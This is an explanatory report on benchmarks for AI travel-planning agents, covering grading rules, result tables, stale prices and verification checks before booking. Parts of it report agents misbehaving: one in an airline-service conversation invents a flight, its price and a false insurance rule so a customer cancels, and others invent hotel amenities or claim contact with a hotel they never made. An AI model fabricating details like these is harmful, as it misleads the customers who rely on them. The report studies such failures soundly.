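Qi and colleagues fail any plan that contains an invented item. They rejected a percentage score because it would hide serious errors. For example, a plan with 19 real items and one invented hotel would score 95%, even though the traveller would have nowhere to sleep.

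TREK's test for invented items checks only whether each item is in its database. For a hotel, it compares the name and city but not what else the plan says, so an agent could invent a free breakfast at a real hotel and still pass. The test also rejected an Istanbul trip planned by Amazon's Nova Pro because it included the Hagia Sophia, a real landmark that is missing from the database. The model must have added it from memory.

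"Unstated needs" is a slightly misleading name, because the request does state the type of traveller. The agent has to work out which facilities that type needs and find them. TREK lists suitable facilities for each type, and a hotel passes if it has at least one of them. The hotel list for "disabled traveler" includes accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms and Braille signs, so a hotel with Braille signs and steps at the door would pass, even for a wheelchair user.

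Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these lists partly because a program can check them. Surveys show that families and disabled travellers have particular concerns, but don't show that they need exactly these facilities.

The travel-time test can be too strict. For two places *d* kilometres apart in a straight line, it requires a minimum gap, in minutes, of

t = min[max(45, 15 + d), 180 + 60d/700].

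The first part of the formula covers travel by land and the second covers flying, and the test uses whichever is faster. Sintra is about 25 km from Lisbon, so the couple would need 45 minutes, which is reasonable. But the test also requires 45 minutes between two museums on the same square, so it fails a plan that allows ten minutes, even though a traveller could follow it. The agents could freely look up the required time, so they had a fair chance to pass, but a failure doesn't always mean the day was impossible.

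TREK includes a reference solution for every task, either a complete itinerary or a refusal with the correct reason. The grading program gives all 800 solutions full marks. Ten doctoral researchers and five people from the travel industry also rated how realistic and workable the itineraries were. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and plans with low ratings were revised.

The reference solutions prove that full marks are possible, but a test can still accept one good plan and reject another, as the museum example shows. The solutions therefore don't support Qi and colleagues' conclusion that every lost mark is the agent's fault rather than the result of strict grading.

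They also had to relax a rule to fit the reference solutions. If the program had enforced the database's full minimum visit times, 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans would have failed, so it never requires a visit to last more than 60 minutes.

### How 15 agents did on TREK

All 15 models ran in the same agent program, with up to 15 paid calls per task, plus free tools for travel times and notes. In the table, "all needs met" combines the tests for requested items, unstated needs, city coverage and budget, and "physically executable" combines those for opening hours and travel time. The last column covers the 267 impossible tasks.

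| Model | Passed every test | All needs met | No invented items | Physically executable | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 50.7% | 94.9% | 86.3% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 32.8% | 92.9% | 44.8% | 93.6% |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 41.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.0% | 25.5% | 85.7% | 28.7% | 84.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 11.8% | 29.8% | 87.1% | 34.3% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10.5% | 19.9% | 81.6% | 40.2% | 75.7% |
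| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 23.1% | 76.2% | 15.8% | 86.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6% | 22.7% | 86.9% | 26.5% | 87.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.8% | 15.8% | 81.2% | 29.6% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 30.2% | 94.6% | 14.1% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 65.5% | 26.1% | 74.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2.6% | 8.4% | 77.5% | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4% | 3.4% | 65.3% | 22.9% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 6.9% | 60.0% | 3.9% | 23.2% |
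| Nova Pro | 0.0% | 5.1% | 72.2% | 6.8% | 59.9% |

GPT-5.6 passed every test on 46.2% of the solvable tasks, while the median agent did so on 6.6%. Qi and colleagues also average the last four columns, and GPT-5.6 scores 79.7% on that measure. The average is a poorer guide for travellers, who need the whole plan to work.

The results for each test show where the agents failed:

| Test | GPT-5.6 failed | Median agent failed | Worst agent failed |
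|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated needs | 53.7% | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| Travel time | 13.3% | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Requested items | 12.8% | 42.6% | 78.2% |
| Multi-city coverage | 9.6% | 21.6% | 47.2% |
| Opening hours | 5.4% | 30.6% | 64.0% |
| Budget | 5.3% | 18.6% | 56.7% |
| No invented items | 5.1% | 18.4% | 40.0% |
| Refusal | 4.4% | 15.9% | 48.0% |
| Single-city coverage | 0.4% | 4.4% | 25.1% |

GPT-5.6 missed travellers' unstated needs about ten times as often as it invented items. The best model in this benchmark usually finds real flights and hotels, but its plans fail because a hotel or attraction doesn't suit the traveller.

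That gap is partly due to TREK's scoring method. To pass the test for unstated needs, an agent must pass a separate check for each combination of traveller type, booking type and city. A trip to three cities for two types of traveller, with hotels and attractions both checked, involves 12 checks. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. GPT-5.6 may therefore choose suitable places much more often than its 53.7% failure rate suggests.

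Weaker models failed for more varied reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented items almost as rarely as GPT-5.6 but missed the travel-time requirement on 85.4% of the relevant tasks, so only 4.9% of its plans passed every test. Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest failure rate on the travel-time test, 93.8%, even though it looked up travel times on 95.6% of tasks, so access to the right number was not enough to pass.

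Refusal scores are high because the instructions list the three possible reasons for refusing and count only direct flights. A real traveller who couldn't fly direct would normally change planes, and no one would give the agent a list of reasons why the trip might be impossible.

More computation didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per task, while Nova 2 Lite used 324,000 and passed 2.6%. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which is designed to reason at length, did worse than Kimi-K2.5. The two are different versions, though, so the longer reasoning may not be the cause.

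The researchers couldn't test Claude models because Anthropic blocked access from their location. They tested Google's open model Gemma but none of its Gemini models. They describe 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best models can do. Newer models have come out since, so the figure may not reflect the current limit.

Each model also ran only once, so the order of models with similar scores could easily change in another run. GPT-5.6 is far ahead of the rest even allowing for its 95% confidence interval of 41.9% to 50.4%.

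### ChinaTravel and TravelBench

TravelPlanner and TREK build their requests from predefined categories. Real travellers ask for things that don't fit such categories, and two other benchmarks handle these requests in different ways.

*ChinaTravel* uses requirements collected from 1,154 people and expresses them in a small formal language. The language has basic parts that researchers can combine into new rules, so they don't have to rewrite the grading program for every unusual request. In an invented notation, a rule for the Boston couple might read:

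cost(flights) + cost(hotel) ≤ 2000 AND check_in(hotel) = landing_date(outbound flight)

The program can evaluate such a rule exactly and compare two valid plans by a preference, such as less travel time. The difficult step is translating the request into rules. If the couple ask for "a day near Sintra", someone has to decide whether a palace garden counts. If the translation is wrong, the program will consistently grade plans against the wrong rule.

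Agents that combined a language model with rule-based planning met the constraints for 37.0% of the human requests, about ten times the rate of agents that used only a language model.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TravelBench, which is based on real users' requests and preferences. Some tasks need a single answer, others require the agent to find out the user's preferences in conversation, and the rest can't be solved. The agents have ten tools, which return stored results of real calls, so the data are realistic and stay the same from one test to the next.

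As Qi and colleagues describe it, TravelBench uses one language model to grade answers against a list of criteria and another to review the grading. This lets it assess a conversation as well as a plan. If the couple haven't said how far they can walk, for example, a good agent asks them. A program can check whether the agent asked a question, but can't easily judge whether the question was useful. *Trip+* runs such a check first, comparing the type of response with the expected type.

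A TravelBench task is unsolvable if the request lacks necessary information, needs a tool the agent doesn't have, or doesn't ask for anything the agent can act on. In TREK's unsolvable tasks, the agent has to discover from the data that no valid trip exists.

### Fixed rules or a language model as judge?

Researchers disagree about which kind of grader to trust. Fixed rules give the same plan the same score every time, cost almost nothing to run again, and show exactly which requirement the plan failed. Qi and colleagues argue that a language model can't provide this certainty, and cite research on several biases in such judges:

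- Position bias means that the judge's preference depends on the order in which it sees the answers.
- Verbosity bias means that it prefers longer answers.
- Self-preference means that it favours text like its own.
- Authority bias means that it gives too much weight to claims that appear to come from an expert or official source.

The scores can also change with the wording of the judge's instructions, or between runs with the same instructions. These problems matter for travel because agents write persuasively. An agent that adds "confirmed with the hotel" might get a higher grade even if it never contacted the hotel. Qi and colleagues have an interest in this argument because they promote their own rule-based benchmark, but other researchers reported the biases they cite.

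Some checks are clearly best done by a program. Suppose the couple's plan states a total of $1,880, but its items add up to $2,080. A program catches the error by adding up the items, while a judge that reads the plan as text may accept the stated total. A program can also simulate a whole trip to grade it, as *TravelEval* (2026) does.

The two kinds of grader can also give different results for the same plan. *Behavior2Trip* reports the share of plans that satisfy every constraint and, separately, the share that pass a language model's more flexible grading. If the language model passes more plans than the rules do, it may have accepted faulty ones, or the rules may have rejected plans that travellers would have been happy with. People would have to rate the same plans to show how much each grader contributed to the gap.

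For the Boston couple's plan, the two kinds of grader could establish the following:

| Question | Fixed rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flight in the database? | Certain answer | Probably, but with possible errors |
| Do the items cost less than $2,000 in total? | Certain answer | Probably, but with possible errors |
| Is the walk near Sintra too tiring? | Only a substitute, such as a limit on distance | An opinion, which may vary |
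| Does the plan explain the risk of rain clearly? | Only whether it gives a percentage | An opinion, which may vary |
| Is the hotel room still available today? | No answer | No answer without a new search |

Certainty in the second column means only that the program applied the rule correctly to the stored data. TREK will reject the ten-minute walk between two museums every time, so repeating the test won't reveal that the rule is too strict. When a judge's scores vary at random, researchers can grade repeatedly and average the results, but averaging won't remove a bias that pushes every score in the same direction.

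Researchers can test both kinds of grader before relying on them. For example, they could take 100 valid plans, move each hotel check-in by one day, and count how many errors the grader catches. They could also ask travellers to rate the agents' plans and compare those ratings with the grader's scores. Qi and colleagues had people rate TREK's reference solutions but left rating the agents' own plans to future work.

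Some benchmarks use both methods. *TripScore* (2025) checks the format and commonsense requirements separately and uses Gemini 3 Flash to judge softer qualities. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on verifiable constraints, including limits on time and money, and reports that even leading models struggle with them. A benchmark that combines the methods should report the two scores separately, so that a high score for a pleasant route can't offset the error of including a hotel that doesn't exist.

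## What a benchmark score says about a real trip

Suppose the Boston couple's agent passes 97% of the tasks in a benchmark. Such scores exist: Cheng and colleagues, who built GroupTravelBench, note that some methods pass more than 97% of TravelPlanner's requests. The couple might conclude that they can rely on the agent's plan for Lisbon. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The test data resemble the data that the agent gets from live services.
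2. Prices and availability don't change between the search and the booking.
3. The grading rules cover everything that can go wrong.
4. A plan that is correct when the agent makes it stays correct.

None of these premises holds completely.

### How closely test data resemble live data

The data in TravelPlanner date from 2022, and the flights and hotels in TREK are all fictional, generated by a program. The prices in Trip+ are fixed reference costs, not live fares. VeriTrip uses saved copies of real web pages, partly so that later changes on the web can't make a request impossible to fulfill.

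GroupTravelBench gives its agents ten tools from real travel products, including flight and train searches, maps and weather. These make it look more realistic, but during a test the tools return stored replies instead of contacting the live services. Cheng and colleagues stored 253,533 real replies in advance, and a program looks for one that matches the agent's call exactly, so even a slightly different search radius counts as a miss.

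When a call has no exact match among the stored calls, the program gives the eight most similar ones, with their replies, to a second language model. That model writes a plausible reply, so a flight search can return a fare that no airline ever offered. GPT-5.1's calls had an exact match 38% of the time, compared with 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. GPT-5.1 made about 12 calls per task, so the second model wrote about eight of the replies for each task.

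An agent that copies such a fare into its plan hasn't fabricated it, because the fare came from a tool's output. The fare can also pass the benchmark's cost check, which compares the plan with that output rather than with an airline's price.

Cheng and colleagues reran four models with access to the live services, and the combined scores changed by at most 0.55 points out of 100. This only partly supports their conclusion that the simulated replies faithfully reproduce the real ones. The live version also checked for a stored reply first, so 37% to 67% of calls got one in both versions. The four models also produced valid plans for only 1% to 8% of tasks, so bad data could do little to lower that part of the score. The result suggests that researchers can compare agents without live data, but it doesn't show that any particular fare was right.

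Real pages can also leave out what an agent needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a 2026 benchmark of sellers' websites, gives the example of a resort page that lists a nightly rate, includes a mandatory charge and doesn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget can open and read the page but still can't tell whether the traveller can afford the stay. A benchmark that stores a complete price for every room doesn't test for this problem.

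### Why a perfect score can hide old prices

Researchers need fixed data to repeat a test, so the data in a sandbox never goes out of date. A fare that the agent finds at noon is still correct at two o'clock. Checking it again before finishing can't improve the plan, so an agent can get a perfect score without ever re-checking a price.

Re-checking can even count against the agent. GroupTravelBench ends the conversation if the agent makes the same call with the same parameters three times, or in two consecutive turns. This is a reasonable way to stop an agent stuck in a loop, as several models were, but it would also stop an agent that found a fare in one turn and checked it again in the next. Training an agent on such a benchmark would teach it not to re-check.

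The score also leaves out the chance that prices change. Suppose the couple's agent produces a correct plan 97% of the time, and its three quotes all hold 86% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the two chances are independent, the couple will get a correct plan they can book at the quoted prices about 83% of the time (0.97 × 0.86).

### Putting change back into tests

Researchers can let the data change and still keep a test repeatable if every agent faces the same changes. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated office software. In one set of tasks, the software moved a clinic session after the agent saw its location but before the agent booked it. The page with the correct location remained available throughout.

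Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, two when it showed a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 when it showed the new location itself. In ten insurance tasks where a payment limit changed, Opus 5 re-checked the limit without help and got all ten right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when it saw the current policy again. The samples are small, but they show that an agent can detect changes in one program and miss them in another.

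Tests like these need to be checked too. If a fare changes before the agent's first search, the agent can book correctly without re-checking the fare, so the test doesn't measure re-checking. Kadu and colleagues therefore confirm that the change comes after the agent has received the old value, that the task still has a solution, and that the grader correctly separates right answers from wrong ones. Their system still caught only 25 of 39 corrupted test records in an externally generated set.

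*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to web pages, including one where a ticket price rises above the buyer's limit after the agent has looked at it.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, changed the tools instead of the data. They represented a simulated online shop as a graph. Each node is a type of information, such as a user's ID or an order's ID, and each link is a relation or a tool that leads from one type to another. Their program, ProEvolve, edits this graph in three steps:

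- It adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, with the data and tools that it needs.
- It adds shortcuts, such as one tool that returns a customer's purchase history directly.
- It removes some tools or links.

A language model proposes each edit, and the program then generates the code and tests it. Because the edits are explicit, other parts of the shop can change with them, and researchers can reproduce every version. Li and colleagues produced 200 versions of the shop and 20 of an airline booking system. The table shows the share of task stages that agents completed in the shop:

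| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Li and colleagues compare the last column with the original shop and find that every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. The version with shortcuts is the better comparison because the edits build on each other, and all five models did worse in the last column than in that version. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because the program generated new ones for each version.

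GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task after the removals, up from 8.1 in the original shop, partly because it kept trying tools that no longer worked. In an irrigation task from *STT-Arena* (2026), an agent that had failed to find a schedule similarly made more than 20 calls with guessed ID numbers for it.

In ProEvolve, giving agents a record of their work in an earlier version of the test environment usually reduced their tool calls but didn't help them complete more of the task, and often made them complete less. An old record could likewise fail to help a travel-planning agent, or make it do worse, after a supplier changes its system, as Duffel did when it introduced a separate error for changed prices. ProEvolve doesn't change fares, so its results don't show whether an agent would notice a new price.

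### What the rules miss

A grading program finds only the errors that its rules cover. In an airline-service conversation from *Beyond Task Completion*, an agent correctly looked up a customer's booking but then offered a flight it had invented, including the schedule and price. It also invented a rule that customers can buy travel insurance only when they first book. The customer finally agreed to cancel the booking in return for a $100 travel certificate. A program that checked only the final booking record could mark that cancellation as correct, although the customer had based the decision on false information.

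An agent may be unable to book a trip for reasons unrelated to the quality of its plan. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) discusses United Airlines' ban on agents that book for customers. A plan with a United flight could get full marks in a benchmark even though the agent isn't allowed to buy the ticket.

Rules can also be too strict, as TREK's travel-time test sometimes is. The most common error in GroupTravelBench was a missing journey between two places in the same city. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this error about 42,000 times in 1,950 runs, or more than 20 times per run. Some of these missing journeys would matter to a traveller, but others may be short walks that a plan doesn't need to include.

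### When a flight or room disappears

A plan that passes every check can still fail if an airline cancels a flight or a hotel closes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested how well three methods revise an itinerary the traveller has already accepted. They took itineraries based on TREK and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable.

In 500 cases, one item disappeared. The trip was still possible in 375 of them. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on the missing hotel, so the correct response was to report that the request was now impossible. In another 200 cases, two or three items disappeared together, but there was always a solution.

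The three methods use the old plan differently:

- Full replanning starts again. A language model extracts the requirements from the request, and a mathematical solver looks for a new trip without trying to keep the old one.
- Hierarchical repair uses no language model. A program treats the plan as a tree of tasks and replaces the part around the missing item. If that fails, it replaces a larger part.
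- Local editing lets a language model add, replace or delete items in the old plan, within a limited number of rounds.

In the table, the two methods that need a language model use Gemini 3.8 Flash. "Plan kept" is the average share of the original plan's parts, such as flights and hotels, that stayed the same in successful revisions.

| Method | Solved, one item lost | Plan kept | Solved, several items lost | Plan kept |
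|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

When one item was lost, full replanning and hierarchical repair solved almost the same number of cases, 485 and 484. But full replanning made 6.6 changes on average, while hierarchical repair made one. The gap was just as large in the 346 cases where both methods found a valid new trip, so differences in which cases they solved don't explain it.

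If the Boston couple's hotel closed after they had paid for their flights, they would want to replace only the hotel. Full replanning could change their flights too and still count as a success. "Plan kept" partly measures this problem, but it leaves out cancellation fees, so losing a $1,280 flight booking counts no more than canceling a cheap hotel for free.

The results also depended on the language model. Full replanning identified all 125 impossible requests with Gemini, but only 68% of them with DeepSeek V4 Flash. When several items disappeared, local editing solved 75.5% of cases with DeepSeek, more than it did with Gemini. Hierarchical repair usually took about two seconds, but it ran out of time after five minutes in 12 of the 200 harder cases.

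Yuan and colleagues told each method which items had disappeared, so the study measures how well a method repairs a plan, not whether it notices that something is missing. An agent that never checks its bookings could do well on this test and still send the couple to a closed hotel.

### Tests on live websites

The consultancy Bain tested three major language models on real travel sites, giving them 60 prompts for flights in the main markets of three large European airlines. The models went directly to an airline's website only about 5% of the time.

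Bain then tried to book with several European and North American airlines and two large online travel agencies. It used the agencies' plug-ins, agents that operate a web browser, and airline links that a model had generated. An attempt counted as a success if it reached the payment page. No single tool got there reliably, although attempts through the agencies went better. Browser agents often got stuck on date pickers or fare menus and repeated the same steps for 10 to 20 minutes before giving up. Others failed at two-factor logins, expired sessions or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block software. Bain's test was small, and an attempt would count as a success even if the price on the payment page differed from the one the agent had quoted.

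Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Emergence WebVoyager*, with 535 tasks on live websites. OpenAI's browser agent Operator completed 68.6% of all tasks but only 35% of those on Booking.com. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original WebVoyager benchmark. OpenAI's figure could still be right, because Akkil and colleagues removed easy tasks and required the agent to use a particular website. Operator is also an old agent now. The revised hotel tasks only require the agent to find a suitable room, so a success doesn't show that it could have booked the room.

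Live tests have the opposite weakness to sandboxes, because they change even when researchers want them to stay the same. More than 75 of WebVoyager's original tasks contain fixed dates, and many of those dates have passed. Akkil and colleagues replaced the fixed dates with dates relative to the day of the test, such as a stay that starts in 20 days. *Back to Basics* (2026) instead describes moving the dates of 64 Booking.com and Google Flights tasks forward by three years. A stay that began on Friday 15 December 2023 would now begin on a Tuesday, with different prices and rooms.

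The same study left out 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were impossible, out of date or on a website that blocked the researchers' browser. Excluding them makes the comparison between agents fairer, but a traveller may need to use an airline whose website blocks the agent.

More recent tests also found problems with basic steps. In *WebRetriever* (2026), human graders found that agents completed an average of only 21.1% of basic navigation tasks. For Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), reporters connected ChatGPT to apps from Booking.com, Expedia and Viator. ChatGPT's first response was that it couldn't use them, and each app worked only after further prompting. Claude handled such connections better. None of these tests measured how often a current agent can complete a travel purchase at the price it quoted.

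### How to measure staleness directly

No one seems to have published what share of the trips a travel-planning agent quotes can still be booked after a set time. The closest figures come from single comparisons, which can't show how quickly prices go out of date.

*Are all Generative AI Chatbots the Same?* compared hotel recommendations from five chatbots with data from Booking.com and TripAdvisor, and found significant differences, especially in price. By contrast, in Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT, Claude, and Google to find the best flight deals*, a journalist looked up flights that ChatGPT's agent had suggested and found that the times and prices matched. That was one person's search, and the agent gave no direct booking links.

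The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports a larger figure from retail, where a study by Product.ai found that 85% of 913 AI price answers matched the current listed price. The wrong answers were off by a median of $300. The article also describes a study by BeSeenByAI, which sells services in this field, of 38 cases where AI assistants had given different prices for the same brand. In 17 of them, the assistants had quoted different plans or billing periods, and in six they had found another company with the same name. A test for outdated prices has to separate them from such errors.

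Such a test could work as follows:

1. Researchers give an agent several hundred trip requests, some for next week and some for months ahead, and let it search live services.
2. They record each offer in the final plan, with its price, dates, number of travellers, country of sale and the time of the search.
3. They immediately ask the supplier for the same offer, with the same details, through a check that bypasses the cache.
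4. They repeat this check after set intervals, such as ten minutes, one hour, eight hours and one day.

The main result would be the share of plans still bookable after time *t*:

B(t) = plans with every offer still available, at no more than the quoted total / all plans

Suppose the agent makes 100 plans, of which 90 are bookable immediately and 60 of those are still bookable a day later. The ten plans that were never bookable failed because of errors such as old cached fares, wrong parameters or invented details, and the agent's provenance records would help to tell these causes apart. The 30 plans that failed later were correct at first but became outdated within the day.

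Those 30 aren't necessarily the agent's fault, because no agent can stop an airline from raising a fare. To test the agent itself, the researchers could return to each conversation after the delay, write "book it", and count how often the agent checks the price again before confirming the total. They could also have a program choose offers at random from the same search results. If the agent's offers failed more often than the random ones, its preference for the cheapest fares might be the reason.

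With 200 plans and a true rate of 80%, the result would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to show a serious problem, but not to rank two similar agents. If each plan had three offers, the five checks on each offer would require 3,000 requests to suppliers and lead to almost no sales. Suppliers limit such requests, so the researchers would need the suppliers' permission.

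Nobody could repeat the live test exactly, but researchers could test several agents at the same time and publish the recorded prices. If the record were complete enough, they could build a sandbox that replays fare increases and hotel sell-outs at the times they happened. Every agent would face the same changes, and an agent that never re-checked a price would lose marks for it.

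## Checks before the traveller relies on the plan

A benchmark score measures how an agent did on test trips, so the Boston couple can't use it to judge whether their own plan is right. The program around the agent has to check that plan before they rely on it. Most of the checks need only ordinary code and the data the agent has already fetched.

### Six checks in order

1. Store every tool output as it arrives, with the call's parameters, the time, and the expiry time if the supplier gives one. This is the provenance record.
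2. Match every flight, hotel, place, price and rule in the draft to an entry in the record or to the traveller's own messages. If a detail has no match, the agent must find a source for it or remove it.
3. Compare the dates, places, units and number of travellers with each other and with the request, and add up the total from the individual prices.
4. Re-price every offer that the traveller is about to buy. If a price has changed, repeat step 3. If the agent has to choose a replacement, start again at step 1.
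5. Tell the traveller which statements are estimates or inferences, and what the agent couldn't find out.
6. Show the exact items, dates, conditions and total, and pay only if the traveller approves them. One approval covers one payment, up to that total.

Re-pricing comes late because it sends new requests to suppliers, which would be wasted on a room for the wrong nights. It comes before consent so that the couple approve a current total. If an offer expires while they decide, the program has to re-price it, then ask for consent again if the total has gone up.

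### The Lisbon plan with five planted errors

Suppose the draft contains one error of each kind:

| Statement in the draft | Entry in the record | Check that catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Flights cost $640 a person (they now cost $710) | Flight search at 12:00 for two adults | Re-pricing |
| The room is booked from 10 to 14 March | Hotel search at 12:04 for those dates | Comparing dates |
| Each traveller has a free checked bag | None | Matching |
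| A named trail near Sintra is worth the trip | A web page about a palace, without the trail's name | Matching, if the program searches the page's text |
| The paths above Sintra will be safe on 13 March | A forecast of a 20% chance of rain in Lisbon | Showing uncertainty, but only with a special rule |

Matching the plan against the tool results removes the claim about a free bag, and the agent writes "not stated" instead. It also removes the trail, unless the agent finds a page that describes it. The room passes because a tool returned it. The program then compares the dates and finds that check-in is on 10 March, the day before the flight lands. The agent searches again for 11 to 15 March, and the room still costs $600.

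The new fare found during re-pricing brings the total to $2,020. A room at $145 a night would lower it to $2,000, but that room is a new item, so the program has to check it from the beginning.

The safety claim is the hardest to catch because it contains no price or name to look up. A developer could restrict weather statements to a fixed form that gives the probability, place and date. The couple would then read "20% chance of rain in Lisbon on 13 March; no information about the paths". Without such a rule, a person or another language model has to notice that the forecast doesn't support the word "safe".

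### Errors that pass every check

A fake hotel on a real booking platform can pass all six checks, because they rely on what the platform returns.

The program's checks can also miss errors in the agent's first reading of the request. If the agent wrongly recorded "one adult" at the start, the program will compare every later call with that record, and calls that repeat the mistake will pass. The same is true if the agent planned the whole trip for Naples, Florida, when the traveller meant a different Naples. The consent screen gives the traveller a last chance to notice "1 adult" or "Florida", but a tired person may approve it anyway.

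The program also can't match something the plan leaves out, such as a visa. A fixed list of topics would help, because the agent would have to fill in a line each for entry documents, bags, local taxes and transfers, or write "not checked".

### Planning with a solver

A developer can prevent many mismatches by letting the language model translate the request and leaving the planning to a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of formal constraints. For the couple's trip, the constraints might include:

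2 × fare + nights × room rate ≤ 2000

check-in date = landing date

check-out date = date of the flight home

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can handle logical conditions and arithmetic together. Any plan it returns meets all the constraints, and given enough time, it will find a plan if one exists. If none exists, it can prove this and list constraints that conflict.

For example, suppose the couple insist on a rooftop pool, the cheapest room at a hotel with one costs $200 a night, and the cheapest fare is $640 per person. Two fares and four nights cost at least $1,280 + $800 = $2,080, which is over their $2,000 budget. The solver reports that the budget, the pool and the four nights can't be combined, and the agent can ask whether the couple would rather pay $80 more or give up the pool.

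Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, applied this method to TravelPlanner. The language model first wrote out the steps for expressing a request as constraints. It then turned each step into code that fetched the data and called the solver. The table compares the results with the model OpenAI o1-preview working alone, and with LLM-Modulo, an earlier method in which outside programs criticise a model's plans:

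| Method | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview alone, with all information supplied | 10.0% |
| LLM-Modulo with GPT-4-Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo with o1-preview | 65% |
| Solver with Mistral-Large | 67.8% |
| Solver with GPT-4 | 90.2% |
| Solver with Claude 3 Opus | 93.9% |

The solver results are for the 1,000 test requests, and the o1-preview results are for a separate set of 180. When GPT-4 first summarised each request in a fixed format, its pass rate on the test requests rose to 97.0%.

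These scores were very high for 2024, but they fall short of Hao and colleagues' guarantee that the method will produce a plan whenever one exists. With Claude 3 Opus, the system returned no plan for 46 of 1,000 trips, all of which were possible, and about 15 more requests received a plan that broke a rule. A solver meets every constraint it receives, so the language model had probably written the wrong constraints. GPT-4's pass rate on the set of 180 also fell from 93.3% to 86.7% when the researchers had another model paraphrase the instructions.

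Hao and colleagues also tested 51 impossible requests with simulated travellers, most of whom refused to change one particular requirement. Within ten rounds of suggestions, the system found an acceptable trip in an average of 78.6% of cases on one set of requests and 85.0% on the other. Without the solver, it found one in about 25% of cases on both sets. That comparison exaggerates the solver's benefit, because the version without it made all its suggestions in a single round.

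Later results also depend heavily on the translation. In the replanning study by Yuan and colleagues, the solver-based method detected far fewer impossible requests with DeepSeek V4 Flash than with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even with a perfect translation, a solver can't correct an outdated fare, and an outdated search result that shows no flights can lead to a proof that the trip is impossible. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect incorrect information in its database. A solver can therefore perform the third check, but the agent still has to re-price the offers.

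### Why a program should run the checks

Early evidence favours fixed rules over a language model for reviewing the draft. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote plans for 180 TravelPlanner requests, and GPT-4-Turbo revised them using feedback from different sources. Before revision, 7.2% of the plans passed.

| Source of feedback | Passed after one round | Passed after four rounds | Plans improved in round one | Plans made worse in round one |
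|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner's own rules | 11.7% | 13.9% | 46.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 6.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.9% | 7.8% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Random feedback | 7.2% | 7.2% | 21.7% | 25.0% |

After four rounds, feedback from the language models was about as useful as random feedback. The models missed errors and objected to plans that were fine, which led to unnecessary changes. The rules had an unfair advantage because the benchmark also used them for grading, and today's models are probably much better reviewers. But even with accurate feedback, only 13.9% of the plans passed. An agent may fail to repair an error that a program has correctly found, so the program has to check the repaired plan as well.

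In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Salesforce researchers Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 agents on 555 simulated customer-service tasks, 93 of which concern travel. One travel task requires the agent to book a flight from New York to San Francisco, four hotel nights and an economy car.

The simulated booking system itself rejects a booking, and leaves its data unchanged, if the flight or room is sold out, the booking reference is unverified, or the agent adds something the customer didn't request. An agent therefore can't complete a booking with an invented reference, even if its message to the customer is convincing.

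An agent passes a task only if it meets all the task's requirements, which can cover the agent's actions, their order, its reply and the final state of the data. On average, the agents passed 77.2% of the travel tasks. The best, the open model Inkling Small, passed 83.9%, and Claude Opus 5 passed 78.5%. All the agents faced the same booking rules, so these results don't show how many bad bookings the rules prevented.

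Individual runs show more clearly how outside checks help. In a payment task, a customer with $180 in an account asked to transfer $1,000. A validation tool rejected the amount and gave the reason. The customer then said they had meant $50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro validated and sent that amount. A flight-booking tool could similarly reject the $640 fare and return the new fare, so that the agent can ask the couple about it.

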